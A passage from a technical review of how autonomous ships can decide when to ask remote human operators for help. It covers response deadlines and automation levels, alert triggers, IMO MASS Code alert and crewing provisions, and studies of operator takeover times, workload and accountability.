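Rødseth and colleagues express the second premise as a comparison of two times. The response deadline, T_DL, is the minimum time for which the automation can keep the operation safe without help. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest time a person needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. A safe handover requires

T_DL > T_MR

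They suggest rough values for T_MR of 1 minute for an operator who is awake but busy with another task, and 20 minutes for a sleeping crew. An average is not suitable for either quantity. If an operator usually responds within a minute but occasionally takes five, T_MR is at least five minutes.

Each function of the ship has its own deadline, and the shortest one applies to the whole ship. If the engine can run unattended for eight hours, the cargo refrigeration for two hours, and navigation for six minutes, the ship's deadline is six minutes. A fault in one function can also shorten another's deadline. A failed steering pump may not endanger the machinery for hours, but in the crossing encounter it shortens the navigation deadline by 1.4 minutes.

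Rødseth and colleagues use the deadline to define four degrees of automation:

| Degree of automation | Response deadline | What this means for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Zero | Has to stay at the controls |
| Partial | Above zero, but the software can't calculate it | Can leave briefly, using own judgement |
| Constrained | The software can calculate it | Can leave if able to return before the deadline |
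| Full | Unlimited | Doesn't have to be at the controls |

A ship that calls for help needs at least constrained automation. With partial automation, the operator has to judge when the ship will need attention, which the ship's request was meant to make unnecessary.

This is in tension with Rødseth and colleagues' doubts about predicting other vessels. If they are right, the software can't calculate exactly how long the ship will remain safe in traffic. It could assume the worst that another vessel might reasonably do, but in crowded water the resulting deadline may be close to zero.

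### From automatic navigation to fallback

For a transit through sheltered water, Rødseth and colleagues describe a controller with four states:

1. **Idle.** The controller waits for the operator in the remote operations centre to hand over control.
2. **Automatic navigation.** The controller is in charge. If traffic becomes too dense, it issues a request to intervene.
3. **Transfer of control.** The controller keeps steering while it waits for the operator.
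4. **Minimum risk condition.** If the deadline expires before the operator takes over, the ship enters a fallback, such as stopping and holding position.

While a person is taking over, the software still has to navigate traffic that it has just classified as too dense for it. Designers therefore have to set the limit below what the software can handle. If it becomes unsafe with more than ten ships nearby, it should ask a person to take over at seven or eight, depending on how quickly the traffic is building up.

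The fallback also takes time. In the crossing encounter, a stop that begins less than four minutes before the CPA is too late to help. The deadline must therefore expire while the fallback can still work, which may be several minutes before a collision becomes unavoidable.

### Fixed limits

The simplest trigger for a request is a fixed limit, such as a number of ships or a wave height. *Conversion Timing of Seafarer's Decision-making for Unmanned Ship Navigation* (Zhang and Furusho, 2017) proposes a scale of nine levels for how far software can decide by itself. At level five, the software usually needs a seafarer's agreement before it acts. Below that level, control passes to the shore.

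In one of Zhang and Furusho's examples, two sailing boats disappear behind a large obstruction. The software extrapolates the first boat's course and speed, and confirms the estimate when the boat reappears. The second boat doesn't reappear, perhaps because it has stopped to fish. The software has no further information, so it calls the shore. The proposal is conceptual, and Zhang and Furusho report no test of it.

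Fixed limits are easy to test, and operators can learn in advance where a ship is likely to call them. But they don't account for how much time is left or how much harm is possible. A rule that reports every lost target would respond the same way to a boat five miles astern as to one half a mile ahead. The crossing encounter might not trigger any limit on traffic, weather or equipment, because it involves a single vessel on a clear day with every sensor working.

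Designers must also choose which quantities to limit. *Development of risk indicators for losing navigational control of autonomous ships* (2022) criticises existing indicators as too general and proposes a Bayesian network method for finding indicators that suit a particular vessel.

### Departures from the forecast

Software can also alert a person when events depart from its forecast. In the crossing encounter, the forecast is that the target will give way, and most vessels that give way have visibly turned by 10 minutes before the CPA. If the target hasn't turned by then, something may be wrong. This trigger works whatever the cause, so designers don't have to foresee that the other officer might be asleep, or might think the two ships have agreed by radio to do something else.

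A trigger that compares a target's position with the software's forecast becomes less sensitive as the forecast becomes more uncertain. If the software predicts the position to within 200 metres, a deviation of 500 metres triggers a request for a person to decide, but if it predicts the position only to within a mile, the same deviation does not. Designers therefore have to combine this trigger with a limit on the uncertainty itself.

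### Weighing the probability against the cost

A third kind of trigger compares the expected benefit of asking with the cost. Let p be the probability that the target won't give way, L the loss that a person's help would avoid in that case, and C the cost of a request. The ship should ask if

p·L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

If the target hasn't turned ten minutes before the closest point of approach (CPA), p is 0.27, and asking is worthwhile if the help would avoid a loss at least 3.7 times the loss from making the request. If the target still hasn't turned six minutes before the CPA, p is 0.69 and the factor falls to about 1.4.

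A collision is far worse than a phone call, so L may well be 100 times C. The threshold is then 1 percent, but the chance that the target won't give way is 10 percent at the start of the encounter. Under this rule the ship would ask for help in every such crossing, before the target had done anything unusual.

The rule is also incomplete because L changes with time. Once less time remains than the operator needs to respond, asking avoids no loss, and the ship has to act by itself. The formula also compares asking now only with never asking. Asking in two minutes might be better still if the target is likely to turn by then and the operator would still have enough time to respond.

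### Supervisory risk control

An online risk model combines many conditions into a running estimate of danger. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, 2020) outlines a way to build one. It cites a review by Thieme and colleagues of 64 collision and grounding models, none of which was directly suitable for autonomous ships.

Their method starts with a hazard analysis called STPA. Analysts list the accidents they want to prevent and the constraints that would prevent them, then look for control actions that could violate those constraints. An action can be unsafe because the system omits it, performs it at the wrong time, applies it for too long or too short a time, or performs it when it does harm. Applied to a request to intervene, this gives a useful list of failures:

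- The ship never asks.
- It asks too late.
- It withdraws the request before the operator has taken over.
- It asks needlessly and distracts the operator from another ship that needs help.

The analysts then trace the causes of each failure, such as an outdated turn rate in the capability model, and build them into a Bayesian network. During the voyage, sensors supply the state of the causes they can observe, and the network calculates how likely a hazardous event is. The result can give a person an early warning. The control system can also use it to reduce the risk itself, which Utne and colleagues call supervisory risk control.

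The tests so far mainly cover this second use. The controller in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022) weighs risk against operating cost to choose the ship's speed, its control mode and which machinery to run. Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023), in *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, formally verified such a controller against safety and performance requirements and compared it with data from a crewed ship on two coastal routes. Its speed and manoeuvring were similar to the crew's, which suggests that it was about as cautious as they were. But this similarity doesn't show whether the controller would detect a situation that it couldn't handle.

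The ship can also slow down to give a person more time to respond to a request. At 10 knots, own ship would meet oncoming traffic six nautical miles away in 18 minutes, which is too little time for a sleeping crew. Slowing to 5 knots would increase this to 24 minutes. The ship has to slow down before any risk of collision exists, because a stand-on vessel must keep its speed.

### A risk limit in the route planner

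*Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) puts an online risk model inside a route planner. In the paper's simulation, a 36-metre research vessel enters the harbour of Kristiansund in Norway at 3 metres per second. The planner picks random points on the water and connects them into a tree of possible routes. At up to three places along each connection, a Bayesian network estimates the likelihood and severity of a collision or grounding if the vessel passed there on that heading at that time.

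The network has five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, with weights of 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256. For each kind of accident, the planner multiplies the probability of each level by its weight, adds the results and divides by 256. It then combines the two scores:

r = 1 − (1 − r_collision)(1 − r_grounding)

Suppose a collision has a 2 percent chance of being catastrophic and a 10 percent chance of being critical, the next level down. Its score is 0.02 + 0.10 × 64/256, or 0.045. With a grounding score of 0.08, the total is 0.125. The planner rejects any connection where the total exceeds 0.15 at a sampled point, even if the average along the connection is low.

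This limit would make no sense as an accident probability, because a place with a 14 percent chance of a catastrophic collision and no other danger would pass. Gezer and colleagues set the network's weights themselves and didn't calibrate them to accident data, so the scores are only useful for comparing places. That is enough for choosing between routes, but deciding when to call a person requires probabilities that match how often accidents happen.

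Designers could have the planner call a person when it finds no acceptable route, which it doesn't do now. They would first have to add a time limit, because the published algorithm stops searching only after it has reached the area around the goal. If the risk limit blocked every route, the search would never stop.

Computing time is unlikely to delay such a ship's request for a person to decide. One risk calculation takes 0.19 milliseconds, and the vessel needs a new plan every 16.7 seconds, the time it takes to cover one 50-metre step. That is enough time for about 88,000 calculations, or a tree of about 1,640 points. At 10 knots the vessel would have 9.7 seconds per step, but the tree would shrink only to about 1,250 points because the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of points.

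The model's assumptions matter more. It assumes the target will hold its course and speed, so the target's failure to give way wouldn't raise the estimated risk. It also treats all closest approaches beyond 100 metres alike, so 260 metres in the crossing encounter would count the same as several miles. A 100-metre limit may suit a small vessel in a harbour, but own ship would need a much longer one. The planner also doesn't account for COLREG, so it might plan to pass a vessel on the forbidden side.

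The planner keeps the network's results for every point it has tried, including those it rejected. If the ship asked for help, an operator could use these results to see whether the danger of grounding or of collision had ruled out a route.

### IMO's rules for alerts

IMO's MASS Code calls for alerts that give operators enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action. An alert reading "Steering pump 2 failed" would hardly meet this provision, while "Turns now take four times as long; decision needed within 4 minutes" would come much closer.

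Under paragraph 13.3, each situation should produce no more than one alert, if practicable, and the system should keep the total number of alerts low, especially high-priority ones. This is hard to do. If a steering pump fails during the crossing encounter, one monitor reports the pump, another the loss of redundancy and a third the dangerous target, while the calculated deadline gets shorter. To combine these into one alert, the software has to trace the shorter deadline to the pump failure. Operators should be able to handle the alert only at the station responsible for the task, although other stations may display it. The master should receive alerts at all times.

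Paragraph 13.4 gives examples of alerts that are specific to autonomous and remotely operated ships:

- The ship enters a fallback state or recognises that it needs to.
- It leaves its operational envelope and can't enter a fallback state.
- An equipment failure affects its autonomous functions or significantly increases the risk.
- A critical system exceeds its operational design domain or is about to.
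- The remote operations centre has a problem of its own, such as a power failure.

Doubt about another vessel's intentions isn't among these examples. A conventional alarm for dangerous targets would probably sound in the crossing encounter, since the CPA is only 260 metres, but it would also sound for a target that was certain to give way. Designers can cover this doubt by including a limit on uncertainty in the collision-avoidance system's design domain. Exceeding that limit would then call for an alert under the fourth example. The Code doesn't define "about to" in minutes, so designers also have to work out the warning time themselves.

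### The time left in the crossing encounter

If the target doesn't give way, own ship needs 3.9 minutes to move clear with healthy steering and 5.3 minutes with the steering fault. Subtracting this from the time left until the CPA gives the response deadline. An awake operator uses up another minute of it:

| Ship asks | Steering | Response deadline | Left after a 1-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|
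| 10 minutes before the CPA | Healthy | 6.1 min | 5.1 min |
| 10 minutes before the CPA | Faulty | 4.7 min | 3.7 min |
| 6 minutes before the CPA | Healthy | 2.1 min | 1.1 min |
| 6 minutes before the CPA | Faulty | 0.7 min | None (0.3 min too late) |

If the software waits from 10 minutes to 6 minutes before the closest point of approach (CPA), it becomes much more confident that the target won't give way, but there are four fewer minutes left to act. A ship with healthy steering still has just enough time at that point. A ship with the steering fault doesn't, even if the operator is awake, because it has to ask at least 6.3 minutes before the CPA.

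A sleeping crew would need the request 23.9 minutes before the closest point of approach, or 25.3 minutes with the fault. The ships would then be about six nautical miles apart, and the encounter would not begin until 18.6 minutes before that point. At that distance there is no evidence about whether the target will give way, so the software would have to wake the crew for every vessel on a similar course. Letting the crew sleep therefore only makes sense where such encounters are rare.

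Even when T_DL exceeds T_MR, the operator may have too little time to decide. T_MR ends when the operator is ready to act, so it doesn't include time to call the other ship. With 1.1 minutes left, one unanswered radio call could use up the remaining time.

The deadline is also an estimate. Suppose the software puts the faulty ship's turn rate at 0.25 degrees per second, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true rate is two standard deviations lower, at 0.15, the manoeuvre takes 6.5 minutes. A request 10 minutes before the CPA then leaves 3.5 minutes instead of 4.7. Since T_DL is a minimum, the software should use 3.5 minutes.

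A two-step call can recover some of the time. The ship first tells the operator to stand by, and asks for a decision only if the target still hasn't turned a few minutes later. By then the operator is at the controls and has been watching the target, so they can respond much faster. To keep to one alert per situation, the second message should update the first instead of raising a new alarm.

### The cost of needless requests

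Even if asking early is safer, Zhang and Furusho warn that frequent requests can overload the people on shore and lead them to make more errors.

Suppose one operator is responsible for ten ships, each of which has ten crossings like this one a day. In 90 of the 100 encounters the target gives way. If each request occupies the operator for 10 minutes, and requests arrive at random around the clock, the workload looks like this:

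| When the ships ask | Requests per day | Needless requests | Chance that a new request finds the operator busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of every encounter | 100 | 90 | 69% |
| 10 minutes before the CPA, if the target hasn't turned | 37 | 27 | 26% |
| 6 minutes before the CPA, if the target hasn't turned | 14.5 | 4.5 | 10% |

If the operator is busy when a request arrives, the average wait is at least five minutes. A ship that asks 10 minutes before the closest point of approach (CPA) has a deadline of 6.1 minutes with healthy steering, so the operator would barely be in time. With the steering fault, the deadline is 4.7 minutes, and the operator would usually be too late. Needless requests from other ships can therefore cancel the benefit of asking early, even if the operator takes every request seriously.

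The cost C in the formula should include this effect. It also depends on how busy the operator is, so a fixed threshold will be too high on a quiet night and too low on a busy summer afternoon. A shore system that sees all ten ships could adjust the threshold or pass a request to a colleague. The MASS Code supports passing requests on, as it states that stations showing alerts from several ships should be able to delegate them.

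If a monitor checks the ship every second or two, designers can require several warnings in a row before the ship asks a person to decide. The camera monitor tested by Christensen and colleagues flagged about 4 percent of normal frames. Requiring five warnings in a row would add at most 10 seconds' delay, and if the errors in successive frames were independent, five false warnings in a row would occur about once in ten million frames. But successive frames usually show the same scene, so a monitor that wrongly flags an unusual but harmless crane once will probably do so five times in a row.

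### Wrong but sure

All these triggers fail if the software is confidently wrong. Suppose the ship asks a person to decide when the probability that the target won't give way exceeds 0.5. If the software assumes that 98 percent of vessels give way, it calculates a probability of only 0.29 six minutes before the CPA, so the ship doesn't ask. If only 70 percent actually give way in those waters, the true probability is 0.90.

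The deadline can be wrong in the same way. If the capability model still uses the healthy turn rate after the steering has failed, the software calculates a deadline of 2.1 minutes when it asks for a decision 6 minutes before the CPA. An awake operator then appears to have a minute to spare but arrives 18 seconds too late.

A lower threshold would help in the first case, but not with a kayak that no sensor has detected, because the software has no track of it and therefore no probability to compare with a threshold. A risk model can have similar gaps. Gezer and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't represent uncertainty about its own structure or about the judgements behind its numbers. If they had left out an important cause of groundings, the network would give a low risk with no indication that the estimate was uncertain.

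The best protection against missing a dangerous situation is to combine triggers that depend on different information. If two triggers each miss 10 percent of dangerous situations and their failures are independent, together they miss only 1 percent. They may still miss 10 percent if both use the same faulty radar track, and the operator has to deal with false alarms from both. A fixed rule to call the operator before every port entry is crude, but it works even when the software detects no problem.

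A person can also watch the ship and intervene without being asked, since the MASS Code calls for an immediate override. But an operator who has to watch for mistakes that the software doesn't report can't leave the controls or look after nine other ships. A ship that needs this supervision has only partial automation in Rødseth and colleagues' terms, even if its software displays a deadline.

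## Whether the person who is asked can take over in time

An autonomous ship benefits from asking for help only if it can reach a person who then makes a better decision than the software would have. Researchers have mostly studied how quickly people respond, which is easier to test than whether they decide better.

To take over, a person has to reach the controls, understand the situation and choose an action. Studies often time only part of this process, so their figures vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on automated cars, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with means in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Ship's masters report needing minutes, but the times are not directly comparable because a driver is already at the wheel and can see the road, while a master may be in a cabin several decks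 below the bridge.

### Calling the master to the bridge

A similar handover already happens on conventional ships when the officer of the watch calls the master, who has to take charge of a ship that has been sailing without their involvement. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) used these calls as a stand-in for takeovers from an autonomous ship. In an online questionnaire, 47 master mariners estimated how long they need to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. Their estimates averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call.

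The masters also recalled particular calls. In their most recent emergency, they took an average of 3.2 minutes to respond and had 10.3 minutes before it would have been too late to act. In their most stressful call, they took 3.1 minutes but had only 8.1. They seem to respond equally fast whatever the reason for the call, perhaps because the officer has no time to explain how urgent it is.

These figures come from memory, and only 37 of the 47 masters answered every question. Masters who once arrived too late may be less likely to fill in the questionnaire. Because the masters gave a single combined time, the answers don't show how much of the 2.9 minutes was spent walking to the bridge, which a remote operator sitting beside the console wouldn't have to do.

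The maximum response time must also cover the longest times that masters gave. For an emergency, nine masters answered five minutes, and the longest answer was ten minutes.

The most stressful calls from officers to masters were more often about collision avoidance than any other subject, even though masters have usually dealt with such encounters many times. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that the officers called too late. Software that waits until it is nearly certain before calling its operator would also call too late.

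### People already at their screens

Even a person already sitting at the controls needs time to take over. Christensen and colleagues cite first experiments by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that a takeover may take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people in simulated interventions. Each participant dealt with two critical events. In one, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the other, the participant had to notice the problem and take over unprompted. The researchers varied five conditions:

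| Condition | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigator or video gamer | Neither group did better than the other |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with minor effects on performance |
| Vessels to supervise | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
| Decision support | Present or absent | Worse performance without it |

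The experiment had 32 participants and tested five conditions with two settings each, which make 32 combinations. Comparing the about 16 people who watched one vessel with the 16 who watched three shows that extra vessels made performance worse. But with roughly one person for each combination, the experiment can't show how often a navigator with three vessels and 20 seconds would fail.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) appears to analyse the same experiment, so its results aren't independent confirmation. It found that the available time had the largest effect on takeovers, followed by task complexity and whether the operator got a warning. Boredom had a significant effect only in combination with the available time. This makes sense, since a bored operator who needs an extra ten seconds has them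 to spare in a 60-second window but not in a 20-second one.

Cheng and colleagues also built a Bayesian network that estimates the probability of each human error. They calculate each probability as the share of trials under given conditions in which the error occurred. If an error depends on three conditions with two settings each, there are eight combinations, so 32 participants leave only four per combination. With one trial per participant, the estimate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. The network is useful for ranking the conditions, but these probabilities are too coarse for a safety case.

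Experience had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Even if 3 of 16 navigators and 8 of 16 gamers had failed, the difference in failure rates wouldn't have been statistically significant, though finer measures such as reaction time could reveal more. The simulated vessel was a copy of the milliAmpere2, a ferry designed to cross a 100-metre canal. A gamer may be as good as a navigator at stopping a small ferry in time, but much worse at recognising from several miles away that a ship is towing nets.

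### How early the ship would have to ask

Adding the response time to the 3.9 minutes that own ship needs to move clear in the crossing encounter, or 5.3 with the steering fault, gives the latest moment at which it can usefully call someone:

| Response time | Basis | Latest request, healthy steering | Latest request, faulty steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Inland vessels, simplified scenarios | 4.2 min before the CPA | 5.6 min |
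| 1 minute | Rough value for an awake but busy operator | 4.9 min | 6.3 min |
| 2.9 minutes | Masters' average in an emergency | 6.8 min | 8.2 min |
| 5 minutes | Answer given by nine masters | 8.9 min | 10.3 min |
| 10 minutes | Slowest master in an emergency | 13.9 min | 15.3 min |

Someone who needs ten minutes to take over would have to be called less than five minutes after the encounter begins, when many vessels that will give way haven't turned yet. A larger share of the ship's calls will therefore be unnecessary if the person needs longer to take over.

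None of the response times in the table comes from a cargo ship's remote operations centre. An operating company would have to measure its own times by making unannounced calls at different hours and while the operator is busy with other work.

### When a person improves the decision

Arriving in time doesn't guarantee a better decision. Suppose the ship shows the operator its planned manoeuvre, and the plan is wrong with probability e. The operator overrides a wrong plan with probability s and a right plan with probability f. In the simplest case, overriding always corrects a wrong plan and always spoils a right one. The probability of a wrong manoeuvre is then

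P(wrong) = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only if

e > f/(s + f)

If the operator catches 80 percent of wrong plans and rejects 10 percent of right ones, the operator's review reduces errors only when more than about 11 percent of the ship's plans are wrong. When 30 percent are wrong, review cuts the error rate to 13 percent, but when only 5 percent are wrong, it raises the rate to 10.5 percent. With less time to think, the operator might catch 60 percent of wrong plans and reject 20 percent of right ones, and review would then reduce errors only when more than 25 percent of the plans are wrong.

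So a person helps most if the ship hands over the decisions it is likely to get wrong, and could do harm by reviewing every decision. The fourth premise therefore depends on the first, that the software can tell when it is too unsure.

The calculation undervalues the operator in open water, where several manoeuvres may be safe and a needless override may delay the ship by only a few minutes. A missed collision is also far worse than a needless turn, so asking the operator would be justified even below the break-even point. But in a narrow channel, a needless turn can itself be dangerous. To test the premise directly, researchers have to run the same encounters with and without the operator, and include enough cases in which the ship's plan is right.

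### What the ship has to show

A human officer who hands over to the master can answer questions. In their most stressful calls, 27 of the 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 said this of the bridge's alarms and automatic messages. Eleven said the alarms were ineffective. The comparison is a little unfair because designers never meant alarms to replace a briefing, but on an uncrewed ship the automation has to provide both the alarms and the briefing.

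*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) examined 100 studies and found that unsafe human actions cluster around handovers and emergencies. It recommends that the system present its decision, the reasons for it and the alternatives. Its suggestions include showing the closest point of approach and the time to it on the chart, and tracing which collision rule the software has applied. An operator also needs to know how confident the software is and how much time is left.

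In the crossing encounter, 10 minutes before the CPA and with the steering fault, the display could contain:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason for the call | The ship on the left should give way but hasn't turned; 27 percent chance that it won't |
| Own ship's condition | Turns take four times as long as normal |
| Plan | Hold course, then turn 60 degrees to starboard 5.3 minutes before the CPA if the other ship still hasn't turned; passes at 0.54 nautical miles |
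| Alternative | Start to stop 6 minutes before the CPA; passes at 0.40 nautical miles |
| Time left | 4.7 minutes to take over |

The 27 percent figure is useful only if the software's probabilities are calibrated. The operator should also be able to see the assumptions behind it, such as 90 percent of vessels giving way, because local knowledge might contradict them. The display also needs to show who is steering, which several participants in the milliAmpere handover trial couldn't tell.

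A recommendation may also discourage the operator from forming an independent view. Designers could show the traffic first and the ship's plan a few seconds later, but the delay would leave the operator less time to act. It may be worthwhile with five minutes left but probably not with one.

Zhang and colleagues propose an adaptive display that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts the content and timing of its explanations. The measures they review include brain recordings and behaviour. Such a display could avoid giving a long explanation to someone who has 40 seconds to act. But its estimate can be wrong too, and the operator may not notice if the display leaves out something important. Keeping the plan, the time left and the controlling station in fixed positions on the screen would limit the harm from such errors.

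Lynch's (2025) University of Southampton thesis, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, looks for design faults in a control centre before it is built. It combines interviews with a step-by-step analysis of an environmental survey, which predicted errors that the design of a control centre could cause. It also includes observations of human-machine teams and compares what happened in a failed drone landing with what was supposed to happen. The resulting design and training principles cover operators' expectations of the automation, their supervisory role, the digital information they have to process, and recovery from faults. These methods can show that a display could lead operators to make a particular mistake, but they don't measure how often operators would make it or how long a takeover would take.

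### How seafarers respond to advice

Even a good explanation may not change what the operator does. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) surveyed professional seafarers and nautical students. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents had to imagine that they were the master, had been called late by the officer, and were now seeing the traffic for the first time.

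The participants looked at chart and AIS images and described what they would do. They then saw the same images with advice from a "maritime assistant", including scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced its decision. The first scenario was a clear encounter, and the second added four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. The assistant was a mock-up whose output the researchers drew by hand, and they always made its advice correct.

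Participants mostly disagreed that the assistant was unreliable or deceptive, but were neutral about positive statements of trust. Their trust hardly differed between the two scenarios or by amount of sea experience. They also tended to disagree that the assistant had changed what they intended to do. Most of them had already chosen the expected action, so correct advice gave them little reason to change. Testing whether advice improves decisions would require cases that people often get wrong, as well as cases that the assistant gets wrong.

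In written comments, participants valued the help with situational awareness but worried about faulty sensor data and over-reliance. One feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another expected junior officers to stop learning how to judge traffic. The participants were giving opinions about an imagined system, but they know how young officers learn the job.

### A copy of the ship's system ashore

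Porathe suggests two aids for remote operators. One is a display that appears automatically with an alarm and is designed to get the operator "quickly into the loop". The other is a copy of the ship's AI system that runs in parallel in the control centre, so that the operator keeps a picture of the situation when the connection briefly fails.

While the link works, the copy would receive the ship's data and update its own estimates. When the link drops, it would use the last known state to predict where the ship and its targets are now. Since the ship runs the same software, the copy can also predict what the ship is likely to do. An operator could use the copy to try out a manoeuvre without sending anything to the ship.

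The copy becomes less reliable with every second of the outage. If the target in the crossing encounter turns 40 degrees just after the link fails, and the copy keeps it on its old course, the displayed position is wrong by about 100 metres after 30 seconds. The display must therefore show how old the last real data are. The copy also contains any errors in the original. If the capability model on the ship has an outdated turn rate, the model ashore has it too, so agreement between them is no evidence that either is right.

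### What the MASS Code asks of operators

According to the IMO's MASS Code, operation without any human interaction has limitations, so crew and remote operators who manage an autonomous ship should "always be able and prepared" to take over its autonomous functions without putting the task at risk. They should also be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions where appropriate, and intervene.

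Under paragraph 8.7.4 of the Code, operators should have "ample time" and enough information to establish situational awareness and assume responsibility. The Code does not specify how many minutes are ample. A single number would be hard to justify, because three minutes' notice may be plenty in the open sea, but in a harbour an operator may need to take over much sooner. Without one, a company and the authority that certifies its ship have to agree on how much time the operators need. Under the Code, remote operators should help validate the systems in realistic scenarios before certification, which would be a good opportunity to measure their response times.

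"Always prepared" is also open to interpretation. A strict reading would rule out a sleeping crew, and probably an operator who is busy with another ship. If it only means that someone can take over before the deadline, both could be acceptable on a ship that reliably calculates its deadline.

The rules on responsibility are clearer and allow only one master to be in charge at a time. Before taking command from a remote operations centre, a new master needs enough time to become fully familiar with the ship and the centre. A sudden change of master is therefore a poor response to an emergency. It is safer for the operator already on watch to act while the current master stays in command.

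When operation moves between control stations, only one station should be able to control the ship at a time. The centre and the ship should both clearly indicate which station has control, and the ship must remain under control throughout the transfer.

### Several ships per operator

Much of the economic case for remote operation depends on one person supervising several ships. Christensen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published demonstration that one operator can do this robustly and with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. Performance dropped with three vessels in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues. That is reason for caution, but it doesn't establish a maximum, since three ships on an empty ocean may be easier to supervise than one in a busy strait.

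The Code doesn't set a maximum either. Its rule that a ship has only one master at a time doesn't limit how many ships a master can have. The Code calls for a separate crewing document for each ship that a centre operates, and for an overall watchkeeping plan that every authority involved has approved. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the authority may have to review the assumptions behind that approval.

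Calculations that treat requests from different ships as independent can make a centre look safer than it is. If jamming disrupts satellite positioning in a fjord, all the ships there may request help at once. If three ships call the same operator and each needs five minutes of attention, the second waits five minutes and the third waits ten. Ten minutes is longer than the 6.1-minute deadline for a ship that requests help 10 minutes before the CPA with healthy steering. Under the Code, abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship should count as alarms. An alarm alerts the operator, but the centre also needs spare staff, or ships that can use different fallbacks without getting in each other's way.

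### Fading attention and skills

Long periods of monitoring make it harder to respond. Wróbel and colleagues point out that people are poor supervisors of highly automated systems because their minds drift when they have nothing to do. In an experiment by Veitch and colleagues, 30 minutes of monitoring had a minor effect, but this is only slightly reassuring because a four-hour watch is eight times as long.

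Reliable software makes the problem worse, because it is hard to keep watching carefully for something that almost never happens. If a ship has ten encounters a day and its software makes an unreported mistake in one of every thousand, an operator supervising only that ship will face such a mistake about once every 100 days. An operator supervising ten ships would face one about every ten days, but would have only a tenth as much time to watch each ship.

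Operators can't rely on the ship to call when it needs help, because the software can't report mistakes it doesn't notice. Under the Code, watchkeeping duties should keep operators attentive. Regular tasks such as approving a route change or identifying a vessel might do this if they matter to the voyage, whereas pressing a button every ten minutes would only show that the operator is awake.

Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects that on long ocean crossings one operator will oversee several ships and seldom need to intervene, and so may lose skills and "ship sense". A remote operator may also lack the routine practice that masters of conventional ships get by commanding a ship every day, although masters face few emergencies too. Those in the Polish survey who had received emergency calls reported an average of about 11 in their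 whole careers.

Simulator training and planned periods of manual control could replace some of the practice that operators lose when software steers the ship. The Code calls for training and drills, but authorities may accept remote experience in place of sea time when an operator renews a certificate. An operator might then renew it after years in which the software did nearly all the steering. Requiring a minimum number of manual or simulated encounters for renewal would ensure that operators had some practice.

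### Who gets the blame

The Code makes the master responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times. If the software makes a mistake without reporting it, or alerts the master too late, the master may be held responsible for an accident that nobody in that position could have prevented. The safety researcher Gunhild Sætren argues in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* that human control must be more than a "symbolic emergency button" and requires real authority, situational awareness, time and the ability to intervene.

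The experiment by Veitch and colleagues supports this concern. Performance fell with more vessels, less time and no decision support. The company decides how many ships an operator supervises, and designers largely determine how early the ship alerts the operator and what information it shows, so an operator who fails under bad conditions may have had no say in them.

Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that human error accounts for 89 to 96 percent of collisions, but such figures omit the accidents that people prevented. Jirak and colleagues also caution that attributing accidents to human error alone oversimplifies them.

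Keeping one person in charge makes sense because divided responsibility could leave everyone waiting for someone else to act. But the person in command need not bear all the blame. Under the Code, the organisations that develop, deploy or operate the software should also be accountable for it, and part of Lynch's thesis maps the decision-makers in the wider system around the ship.

After an accident, investigators would need to know what the operator could see and how much time the operator actually had. If an outdated turn rate makes the displayed deadline later than the real one, an operator can meet it and still act too late. A log that stores only the times of the call and the response would make this operator look at fault, so it must also store what the display showed.

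### Asking for one judgement

The operator may only need to supply one piece of information that a person can provide faster or more reliably than the software, rather than take over completely. For example, the ship could keep steering itself while the operator answers the question "Is this vessel fishing?"

In the earlier example, the probability that the target is fishing rises to 0.40 if it hasn't turned by 10 minutes before the CPA. Suppose the operator can tell fishing vessels from other ships in the camera picture with 95 percent accuracy. The probability rises to 0.93 if the operator says the target is fishing, and falls to 0.03 if the operator says it isn't. In the first case, own ship almost certainly has to give way, and it can start to turn with plenty of time left. The operator doesn't have to learn how the ship handles or take the controls.

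If the operator's answers were 70 percent accurate, the same answers would move the probability only to 0.61 or 0.22. The software therefore needs a measure of how reliable the operator's answers are, and the operator needs to be able to reply "can't tell". An operator who feels obliged to choose could raise the confidence of the ship's estimate without providing better information.

This approach partly addresses the objection about response times, and a person could probably handle more ships this way. It may also help operators keep their skills, since they would make small judgements about traffic throughout the watch. Veitch and colleagues didn't test it in their takeover experiments, so it's unclear how much time it would save.

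Asking the operator a specific question works only if it is the right question. An operator who zooms in on the target to look for nets may miss a kayak close to the bow of the operator's own ship. The question should therefore appear on a picture of the whole situation, and the operator should be able to report something else or take full control.

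## How self-assessment is tested and how it has performed at sea

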